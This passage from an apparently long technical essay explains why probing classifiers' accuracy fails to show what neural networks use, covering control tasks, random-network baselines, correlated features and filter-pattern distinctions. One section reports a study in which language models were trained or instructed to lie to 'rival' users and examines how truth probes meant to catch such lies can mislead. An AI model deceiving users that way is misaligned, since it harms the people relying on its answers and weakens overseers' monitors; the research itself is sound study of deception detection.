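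The comparison with statistical modeling is weakest at the outcome variable. Price is the outcome variable both for people who want to explain eBay prices and for people who want to predict them. A regression of price on auction length may give a biased estimate of how length affects price, but it does estimate that effect. A probe predicts z from the activation, whereas use concerns the effect of the activation on y, which no coefficient in the probe's regression estimates. The probe also predicts a cause from its effect, since the subject's number influences the activation and the probe infers the number from it, much as a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms.

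A probe's accuracy does not depend on the model's output, y, so it cannot show whether the model uses the concept. If two networks share their first l layers, a probe trained on layer l to predict grammatical number will be the same for both and equally accurate, even if only one network uses number in its later layers. More data would make the estimate of that accuracy more precise, and a better probe would raise it, but neither would distinguish the two networks.

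Inspecting the probe's weights doesn't show what the model uses either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements and split its direction into features found by a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features chosen using their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as the features that aligned most closely with the probe.

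A researcher could also record y and check whether the probe and the network fail on the same inputs, as Giulianelli and colleagues did for number in their LSTM. Shared failures are better evidence than accuracy alone, but they are still an association. A long or unusual sentence might make both the probe and the network fail without either error causing the other.

The choice of method also fits Shmueli's scheme imperfectly, because researchers often choose a probe as an explanatory modeller would but judge it by its predictions. Someone who only wanted to predict z would use the most accurate classifier. Probing researchers often use a linear one and accept lower accuracy, because a more flexible probe might learn to compute the concept from other information in the activation.

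Shmueli writes that experimental data are greatly preferable for causal explanation when researchers can get them. Social scientists usually can't, but anyone with access to a network's weights can set an activation to any value, rerun the same sentence and see what changes. In amnesic probing, for example, researchers delete a concept from the activations and measure how the output changes. Since they can run such experiments, researchers have little reason to rely on a probe's accuracy to judge whether the model uses a concept.

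### Control tasks

Accuracy can mislead even as a measure of what an activation contains, because some of it may come from what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from an activation that preserves everything about the input. They propose a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising.

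Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word in a newspaper text one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that common tags stayed common, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and recalling its tag, and it can only guess on words absent from the training data. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

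They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers of LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions. The table gives results for its first layer as percentages.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

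The probe with 1,000 hidden units was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, and more than twenty points more accurate at memorising nonsense labels. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, the usual remedy, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and units during training, left selectivity at 4.1.

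The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The large one often tagged words such as "Systems" in a company's name as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately and then combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do. If so, the large probe's tags partly reflected a feature that the probe itself had constructed.

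Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier researchers had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut to predict the part of speech.

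Selectivity is a flawed measure of a probe because accuracy on the control task also reflects the activations. A control label depends only on the word, and activations contain information about the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that gets labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, less than 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gave it the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

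Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so no probe can do better than a lookup table that gives unknown words the most common tag. They also argue against preferring simple probes. If the aim is to estimate how much information an activation carries about a concept, the most powerful probe gives the best estimate.

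Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe and correct its errors. Arbitrary labels take many bits even when a large probe eventually memorises them, while a concept that is easy to read from the activations takes few. Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues found a correlation between this measure and behaviour, in that models tended to make predictions consistent with the properties that were easiest to extract. Ease of extraction may therefore be a useful hint about which concepts to test for use, but the correlation does not show that a model uses any particular concept.

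Control tasks of this kind suit properties of single words, but researchers can adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other connection between activations and labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. On average, their AUROC was higher by 0.284 in the Llama model tested (3.1 8B) and by 0.263 in the Qwen model (2.5 7B).

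A selective probe has done more than memorise arbitrary labels. Barez and colleagues also take high selectivity to indicate that the network genuinely encodes the property, but that doesn't follow if "encoded" has its causal sense. For example, a probe might predict the subject's number from the layer 0 activation at "admires" and similar verbs. The subject has no effect on that activation, but the difference between "admires" and "admire" recurs across thousands of verbs, so the probe could learn a general rule and be highly selective. Selectivity also isn't evidence about whether the network uses the property, because neither the real task nor the control task involves the network's output.

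### When training never required the property

If a network keeps only the information its training task needs, as one might expect, a successful probe would be a fair sign that the probed property is relevant to the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that assumption by training networks on data in which the probed property never varied.

The task was natural language inference. Given a premise such as "Two children played in the park" and a hypothesis such as "Some children were outdoors", the network had to classify the premise as implying the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. Each network contained an *encoder* that turned a sentence into a single vector. One encoder added up the vectors of the words, and the other three were LSTMs that combined their states in different ways. All started from GloVe embeddings, which are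 word vectors that other researchers had computed from large amounts of text.

Ravichander and colleagues took a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs and extracted the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They also built a set with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178). Tense cannot help to distinguish implication from contradiction if every sentence is in the past tense. They trained encoders on these sets and, for comparison, trained the same encoders on equally large samples in which the property varied. They then probed all the encoders with new sentences of both kinds, such as past and present, and made sure that words that gave away the label did not appear in both the training and test sentences.

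The table shows the range of probe accuracy across the four encoders, in per cent. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last two columns are for encoders that started from random word vectors instead of GloVe.

| Property | GloVe, property varied | GloVe, property constant | Random, property varied | Random, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4–82.9 | 78.4–82.8 | 61.1–63.9 | 61.4–63.1 |
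| Subject number | 76.6–81.5 | 75.7–79.5 | 67.3–70.3 | 67.0–70.6 |
| Object number | 72.7–76.1 | 72.4–75.5 | 63.6–64.7 | 62.0–64.3 |

With GloVe embeddings, probe accuracy differed by at most 2.6 points between an encoder trained on data where the property varied and its counterpart trained on data where the property was constant. In two of the twelve comparisons, accuracy was higher for the encoder whose training task never required the property. Probe accuracy alone could not have shown which encoders had been able to use tense in training.

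Much of the information came from the word embeddings. GloVe already gives "walk" and "walked" different vectors, and the encoder can pass the difference on without using it. When Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on the full collection of 392,702 pairs, replacing GloVe with random starting vectors lowered probe accuracy by 12 to 24 points for tense and by 4 to 11 points for the other two properties. For one LSTM, probe accuracy for tense was even lower after training on the full collection (74.6%) than after training on the smaller varied sample (80.4%). When a network starts from pretrained parts, a probe's accuracy therefore reflects both their earlier training and the network's own.

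The embeddings explain only part of the accuracy. Probes still beat guessing by 10 to 20 points on encoders with random starting vectors, and whether the property had varied in training again made almost no difference. Past-tense and present-tense sentences may also differ in words other than the verb, which could account for some of the remaining accuracy.

Ravichander and colleagues sorted the control sentences with a parser whose labels matched the standard ones only about 88 to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense set. They avoided this problem in a second experiment with artificial "sentences" made of the letters a, b and c. A premise implies a hypothesis if both start with the same letter, a or b, so "a" implies "ab" but not "ba". The letter c never comes first, so it doesn't affect whether one string implies another. They then probed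 the trained encoder for whether a string contained a c.

They placed the c in four ways: at random in half of all strings, only in premises that begin with a, in every string that begins with a, or in both strings whenever the implication holds. The last two placements give the network a partial or complete alternative to the real rule, so encoding c might help it do the task. But the probe did considerably better than chance in all four cases, including the one where c was pure noise. Larger probes did not consistently do better. Shrinking the encoder lowered the probe's accuracy but left task performance about the same. This suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

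These experiments show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a task requires, but they do not show that the encoders failed to use tense. An encoder trained only on past-tense sentences might still give different answers if someone rewrote the premise in the present, because it was never trained to ignore that change. To test whether the encoder uses tense, a researcher would have to change its internal representation of tense and see whether the output changes.

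### Probing a network that has learned nothing

A more drastic comparison is to probe a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Probes, feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of such networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number.

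The proposed remedy treats an explanation as a statistical hypothesis and tests it against a stated alternative. For a probe, the researcher measures accuracy on the trained network, makes B copies with random weights, and trains a new probe on each. If k of the copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied the test to BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite failing the test, and its advantage over the random networks clearly grew in the later layers.

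Probes do well on random networks because random layers transform their input without destroying the information in it. Reviews containing "awful" still produce different activations from reviews containing "wonderful", and the probe learns to tell them apart. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searched for concepts in small groups of activation dimensions, attributes the above-chance scores of its random networks to similarities between word embeddings that survive the random layers. In its experiments, trained networks still scored higher than random ones, at 0.80 versus 0.61 for Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.84 versus 0.68 for Mistral 7B, where 0.5 is chance.

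In other cases, probes score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to design molecules and an untrained copy, using the same 32,054 molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained copy, and the trained network was not ahead by more than 0.036 on any property. The untrained copy scored slightly higher for molecular size and weight. Yet only the trained network could produce good molecules that chemists could synthesise. The paper concludes that its probes were insensitive to what training had achieved.

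*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trained networks to compute properties of permutations, which are reorderings of a list, then probed them for properties they had not been trained on. The average R² was 0.207 for networks trained on one property and 0.308 for those trained on eight, compared with 0.215 for random networks. Training on one property did not raise the average, but without the random networks for comparison, a reader might have credited that training for the 0.207.

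Combining this baseline with others can show more. When Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained LSTM, a probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, close to the 96.6% from ELMo's trained second layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that probes on the trained layer depend less on recognising individual words. In earlier work, Zhang and Bowman separated trained from untrained networks by giving the probe fewer examples, which made memorising harder.

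A random-network baseline tests whether training made a concept easier to decode, not whether the network uses the concept. Training might make a concept easier to decode as a by-product of something else, without the network using it. Training could also leave decodability unchanged but teach the later layers to use information that was present from the start, which is one possible reading of the molecule results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. It uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for reporting decodability as evidence that a network computes something. A smaller p-value cannot fix that mistake, because the test still measures the wrong quantity.

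### What high and low scores support

A linear probe with high held-out accuracy shows that information about the concept is available to later layers, at least on inputs like those in the probing dataset D_P. A layer typically begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so one unit in the next layer could compute the same weighted sum as the probe. Whether any unit does so depends on that layer's weights, which aren't used in training or testing the probe.

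Later layers can also leave such information unused. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) collected cases in which a language model chose a wrong answer from about fifty candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. Nearly all of the network's computation was over by that layer, but the output did not reflect the answer the probe recovered.

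A probe's high accuracy does not show where in the network the information matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe reached 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. A probe restricted to a single direction was informative throughout layers 0 to 15. Intervening along that direction had the largest effect at layer 5, but neither probe could have singled out that layer. In another model, BAGEL, the paper found that the information was decodable mainly in certain layers, but interventions along a single direction had no effect.

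Low accuracy can mean that the activation lacks the information, or that it holds the information in a form the probe can't read. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are each either +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the concept is present when the signs differ. No straight line separates (1, −1) and (−1, 1) from (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The best linear probe gets three of the four right, and the usual fitting method gives every point a probability of one half. But the product of the two coordinates is −1 exactly when the concept is present, and a small nonlinear probe can learn this. Ravichander and colleagues' letter task has the same structure, since the answer depends on whether two first letters match.

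Real activations show milder versions of the same thing. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, their simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. They took this as a sign that the simple probe could not extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, although the larger probe was also much better at memorising. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats decodability as a matter of degree, because recovering the same information may require more data or a more complex probe.

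Ravichander and colleagues think a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Their reasoning holds for a strong negative result, because later layers can't get information about a concept from an activation that doesn't contain it, whereas information that is present may or may not be used. But the failure of one linear probe trained on a small dataset is weak evidence that the information is absent. The evidence is much stronger if nonlinear probes also fail with plenty of data, and if the same probes succeed on another layer, which would rule out bad labels as the cause.

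A conclusion drawn from a probe's accuracy covers only the layer and position that the researcher probed. At BERT's masked verb, for example, information about whether the subject is singular or plural is missing in layer 0 but present by the middle layers.

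## How correlated features mislead a probe

Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are" to match the noun nearest the blank, whether or not that noun is the subject. Let z be the grammatical number of the subject and s that of the nearest noun, each +1 for singular and −1 for plural. In the sentences a researcher uses, singular and plural subjects are equally common, and z and s agree 90% of the time. At the layer the researcher probes, the activation's component along some direction v is s, and the activation contains no other information about number.

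A probe for z will find v and score 90% on held-out sentences, and no classifier could do better with this activation. But the probe would score 50% on sentences where z and s are independent.

Suppose the researcher intervenes because accuracy cannot show use. Reflecting the activation along v turns s = +1 into s = −1, and the network switches from "is" to "are" every time. This resembles the result Hao and Linzen obtained with BERT, even though this network does not use the subject's number and the activation does not encode it. Changing "author" to "authors" in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy" would leave the activation unchanged.

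The intervention correctly showed that the network uses whatever varies along v. But the researcher mistakenly named that direction after the labels, which also matched the nearest noun in nine sentences out of ten. This is a form of omitted-variable bias. Further interventions along v would repeat the error, because each would change s and the researcher would still call it z.

The original test set was enough to expose the mistake, but the average accuracy of 90% hides it. The probe is right on every sentence where the two nouns agree in number and wrong on every sentence where they differ.

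### Correlated features in trained networks

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) demonstrates this failure in real networks. One network classified whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, and the concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "nobody" or "never". In the standard dataset for this task, negation words are more common in contradictions. Kumar and colleagues trained the network only on examples without such words, so encoding negation would not have helped it with the task. They then trained probes for negation on datasets in which the contradiction and negation labels agreed on a share κ of the examples.

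At κ = 0.5, where the labels are unrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which suggests that the activations held no usable information about negation. The accuracy rose with κ because the probe could predict negation from the network's features for contradiction. The same thing happened in an artificial task, where the network detected number words such as "fifteen" and the concept was sentence length.

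When the activations did contain the concept, the probe scored about 94.5% at κ = 0.5 and again improved as κ rose. The improvement came from the correlated feature, but someone who saw only the higher score might take it as stronger evidence that the network encodes the concept.

To measure this reliance, Kumar and colleagues look at the minority of examples on which the two labels disagree. They divide the probe's accuracy on these examples by that of a clean probe, which they train on examples that all have the same task label. Their *spuriousness score* is how far this ratio is from 1. For the nearest-noun network, the probe gets 0% of the minority right and a clean probe would get about 50%, so the ratio is 0 and the score is 1. In their experiments, the probes' scores rose with κ.

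Correlated features can also come from the setting in which a concept usually appears. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. They then trained a second probe for each concept without using any images of it. For horses, for example, they trained the second probe to separate images that the first had wrongly labelled "horse" from other images without horses. On average over the 148 concepts, the second probes still classified real examples of the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

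The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features. The cosine is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy, because the first probe selected the second one's training images, so some resemblance is likely. Some of the false positives may also share real parts of the concept, as a cow shares legs and a mane-like outline with a horse. But the 74% accuracy shows that a probe can come close to the usual score without training on any examples of its concept.

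### Weight on features the probe does not need

In the negation experiment, the correlated feature made the probe more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can give weight to such a feature even when there is no accuracy to gain. They assume conditions that should favour a clean probe:

- The activation splits into two separate parts, h_z, which encodes the concept, and h_s, which holds the features for the network's main task.
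- A linear probe on h_z alone gets every training example right.
- The researcher uses a *max-margin* probe, which leaves the greatest possible distance between its decision boundary and the nearest training example. Under mild conditions, logistic regression without a penalty approaches this solution on such data if training goes on long enough.

Let u be the weights of the best probe that uses only h_z. The examples nearest its boundary are its *margin points*, and we can scale u so that z(u·h_z) = 1 for each of them. Finally, we assume that some direction e in the other part of the activation, h_s, also separates the margin points by concept, so that z(e·h_s) > 0 for each of them. The activations are centred on zero, so neither probe needs a threshold.

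The proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards e. For a small angle θ, consider the probe

cos θ (u·h_z) + ‖u‖ sin θ (e·h_s),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The tilted weights have the same length as u, so we can compare distances from the boundary by comparing scores. Multiplied by z, the score of a margin point was 1 and is now

cos θ + ‖u‖ sin θ · z(e·h_s).

For small θ, the first term falls below 1 by only about θ²/2, while the second adds an amount proportional to θ, so the score rises above 1. All other examples started above 1, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, so the max-margin probe must give some weight to h_s.

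A max-margin probe can give weight to a feature that agrees with the concept on only a few hard examples. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the concept, z, and the second encodes some other feature. The hard examples lie at (1, 0.5) for z = +1 and (−1, −0.5) for z = −1, and the easy examples lie at (3, −0.5) for z = +1 and (−3, 0.5) for z = −1. The probe (1, 0) classifies all of them correctly with a margin of 1. But the max-margin probe points along (2, 1), with a margin of 1.12, and gives the other feature half as much weight as the concept. Even if easy examples outnumber hard ones by a hundred to one, so that the second coordinate almost always has the opposite sign to z, the max-margin probe still gives it positive weight.

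A correlation across the whole dataset does not guarantee this result. Kumar and colleagues show that when the concept takes up a single dimension, the max-margin probe uses other features only if they separate the margin points. Suppose an activation held both z and s from the nearest-noun example, each as a coordinate equal to ±1. Every example would be a margin point, and s would be wrong for a tenth of them, so the max-margin probe would ignore s. In practice, researchers usually penalise large weights or stop training early. The probe then gives s some weight, because raising that weight from zero reduces the loss on nine examples for every one where it increases it.

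The condition on margin points is easy to meet when activations have many dimensions. If h_s has at least as many dimensions as there are margin points, some direction in it will almost always separate those points, whatever their labels. The image probes above each had 100 training examples and far more than 100 dimensions, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 concepts were perfectly separable in training.

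The proof assumes a frozen activation that divides neatly into two parts, which is rare in real networks. But Kumar and colleagues' experiments did not depend on these assumptions, and their probes still relied more on the main-task features as the correlation rose. Methods that erase a concept by deleting the direction a probe has found have the same problem. The proof also applies to a network's final classifier, so a network trained on correlated data may use a concept that its task does not require.

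### Filters and patterns

A probe's weights can mislead even when nothing else in the activation is correlated with the concept. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers to decode mental states from brain recordings. Many assumed that a large weight on a sensor meant the activity there was related to the mental state. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use an example with two sensors to show why this is wrong. One sensor picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat.

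The same example works for an activation with two coordinates,

h₁ = z + d and h₂ = d,

where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d is an independent disturbance that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The probe with weights (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂ = z, so it is always right. It gives both coordinates weights of equal size, although h₂ carries nothing about z. The probe needs h₂ only to cancel the disturbance in h₁.

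Haufe and colleagues call a probe's weights a *filter*, because they extract the concept from the activation. The *pattern* is the change in the activation that goes with a change in the concept. Here z affects only the first coordinate, so its pattern is (1, 0). For a single probe with weights w, they derive the pattern from the filter by the formula

a = Σw / Var(w·h),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of a is the slope from a regression of one coordinate on the probe's score. In the example, h₁ has variance 1 + 4 = 5, h₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. So Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), and since the probe's score has variance 1, a = (1, 0).

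The mean difference gives the same direction. The average activation is (1, 0) for z = +1 and (−1, 0) for z = −1, so the mean difference is (2, 0). But a probe that points this way uses only h₁, so it is right only when the disturbance leaves h₁ with the same sign as z, about 69% of the time. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) applies the formula to language models and shows that the pattern of a standard probe, the Fisher discriminant, is proportional to the mean difference.

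A coordinate with no information about the concept can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. A channel that contains the signal may also get a small weight. Nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal. Weights and patterns are proportional only when the channels are uncorrelated, which hardly ever holds for brain data.

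A filter also depends on how the disturbances are related in the training data. If h₁ and h₂ had independent disturbances in a new dataset, the accuracy of the probe (1, −1) would drop from 100% to about 64%, which is lower than the mean difference's 69%.

Patterns are the better guide to how the concept affects an activation, but they do not correct for confounding. In the nearest-noun network, s averages 0.8 over sentences with singular subjects and −0.8 over those with plural subjects. The mean difference between the two groups' activations is therefore 1.6v, even though the subject does not affect the activation.

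### The truth or the expected answer

Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a language model lies. They often train these probes on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. On those examples, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so the two labels always agree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a simple game.

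In the game, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also assigns a letter to each value, such as L for 0 and K for 1. These assignments change from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed by always reading the same letter. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every trial, then fitted linear probes for the secret bit, some on ally trials only and others on both ally and rival trials. The table gives their AUROC on held-out rival trials at the final layer, for this model and some others.

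| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to deceive (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to deceive | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals a constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives rivals a constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

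On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer give identical labels, so a probe trained on one is the same as a probe trained on the other. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to one. A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Because a probe that ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order carries as much information as one that ranks nearly every pair correctly, the 0.006 does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

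Probes fitted on both kinds of trial can still decode the bit. They are not just the ally-fitted probes with the sign reversed. The bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can express that rule. However, these probes had about twice as many training examples (700 instead of 350). Jayabahu did not compare the two kinds of probe at equal training size, so part of the improvement could come from the extra data.

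The labels do not determine which of the two readings a probe will learn. The two models in the last rows of the table gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-fitted probes mostly tracked the truth in those models. Even a perfect score on ally trials does not show which reading a probe has learned. Jayabahu applied two probes to Llama-3.1-8B under one instruction to deceive. One probe had been fitted under that instruction and the other under a different one. Both had 100% accuracy on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

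The prompt states the bit, so a probe might be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore also tested a version where the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. This delay makes simple copying unlikely in the new version. But a probe fitted on the stated-bit task scored as low as 0.282 on the new task, so its direction did not represent truth in general.

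Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, can mislead in a real model as the intervention did in the nearest-noun network. On trials where the bit was 1, adding the ally-fitted "truth" direction at layer 32 of an instructed model moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%, depending on the dose. The direction fitted on both kinds of trial predicted the truth better but moved the share only between 37% and 52%. Someone who had fitted only the first probe could conclude that the model's answers depend on its representation of the truth. But Jayabahu added the same amount on every trial, so the direction may have just pushed the model towards the answer 1, which was the truthful answer on these trials.

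### Breaking the correlation

The most direct remedy is a *crossed* dataset, in which the concept and the correlated feature vary independently. For the nearest-noun network, the researcher would write equal numbers of sentences for each singular and plural combination of the two nouns. The probe's accuracy would then be 50%. Jayabahu cites a similar result by Bürger and colleagues (2024), who found that a truth direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes truth with a feature that depends on negation. Adding negated statements separated the two. Inputs for activation patching need to be crossed in the same way.

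Crossing is different from balancing the classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues always used equal numbers of images with and without the object, but this did not weaken the link between an object and its usual surroundings.

A crossed dataset protects only against features the researcher has thought of. Ten binary features have 1,024 combinations, some of which may never occur in grammatical text. If nobody has yet caught a model lying, there may be no labelled lies to train a monitor on. In a small dataset, features that are independent of the concept overall can still separate the margin points by chance.

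Another way to break a correlation is to edit the inputs. In *counterfactual data augmentation*, people change one property of a text, by hand or with handwritten rules, and keep the rest of its meaning the same. Comparing the original and edited texts also directly tests whether a model encodes the property. Kumar and colleagues recommend this method as an alternative to relying on probes for concept removal, but add that its success depends on how varied the edited examples are and whether they cover every aspect of the property.

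When crossing is impossible, researchers can at least test the probe on data from a different source, where the correlation may be weaker. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes recent evidence that probes that do well on familiar data generalise unevenly to new data. A drop in accuracy is a useful warning that the probe may rely on the correlation, but it can have other causes. For example, the accuracy of the probe (1, −1) for the two-coordinate activation drops to 64% when the disturbances change, though the probe never relied on a feature correlated with z. A probe that passes the test may still rely on a correlation that both datasets share.

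### Auditing many concepts at once

A researcher who has labels for the correlated features can also analyse them together with the concept. A probe predicts one concept from the activation. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, reverse this direction with a method called ICON, which measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome the network was trained to predict.

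ICON finds a pair of weighted sums, one of the concepts and one of the activation's dimensions, that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts the variation this pair explains and repeats the search on the remainder. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by the size of their weights and attributes to each concept only the variation that higher-ranked concepts do not explain. It also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains.

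In the nearest-noun network, z and s have a correlation of 0.8, so the subject's number alone would explain 0.8² = 64% of the variation along v. If the researcher also includes the nearest noun's number, that variable explains all of the variation and the subject's number adds nothing.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on classifiers of skin-cancer images. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens onto some of the images and audited a network that had never seen this artefact in training. As the correlation between the artefact and melanoma in the audit data rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ordinary probes gave the artefact up to 12% of the total importance. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. In networks that had learned to rely on the artefact, ICON gave it more importance the stronger that reliance was, up to 43%.

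In simulated images where the effect of each concept was known, raising the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 increased the estimated importance of the irrelevant ones by a factor of 8 to 12 with probes, and by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON was clearly more accurate than seven other methods in the internal layers, but ordinary multiple regression was slightly more accurate at the network's final output.

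With real brain scans, the correct answer is unknown, so Rane and colleagues checked ICON's results indirectly. One network identified binge drinkers from the scans with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON linked the network's last layer mainly to the person's sex, while probes also linked it to body mass index and other health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports ICON's result, although the retrained network also had fewer scans to learn from.

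A second network predicted people's ages from brain scans. Apart from age itself, employment status got the highest probe score, presumably because older people are more likely to be retired, but ICON gave it practically no importance. A statistical test that controlled for age and the other leading concepts also found no significant link between employment status and the network's prediction.

ICON's rule for dividing credit between overlapping concepts is a convention, because the data cannot show which concept the shared variation belongs to. ICON assigns it to the concept with the larger weight. This reduces false alarms, but it could hide a concept that the network uses if a close correlate ranks higher. ICON also detects only linear relationships and can credit only the concepts it is given. If nobody had supplied the nearest noun's number, or an outcome that tracked it, the subject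 would have kept its 64%. Rane and colleagues recommend supplying every labelled concept available and following up the leading ones with targeted tests, because ICON works from observational data.

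## Erasing the concept and watching the behaviour

If a network uses a concept, its behaviour should change when the concept is removed from its activations. *Erasure* is an intervention that changes activations so that probes can no longer predict a concept from them. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT uses a concept by erasing it and checking whether BERT's behaviour changes. The test starts with an ordinary probe, because if no probe can predict the concept, there is nothing to erase.

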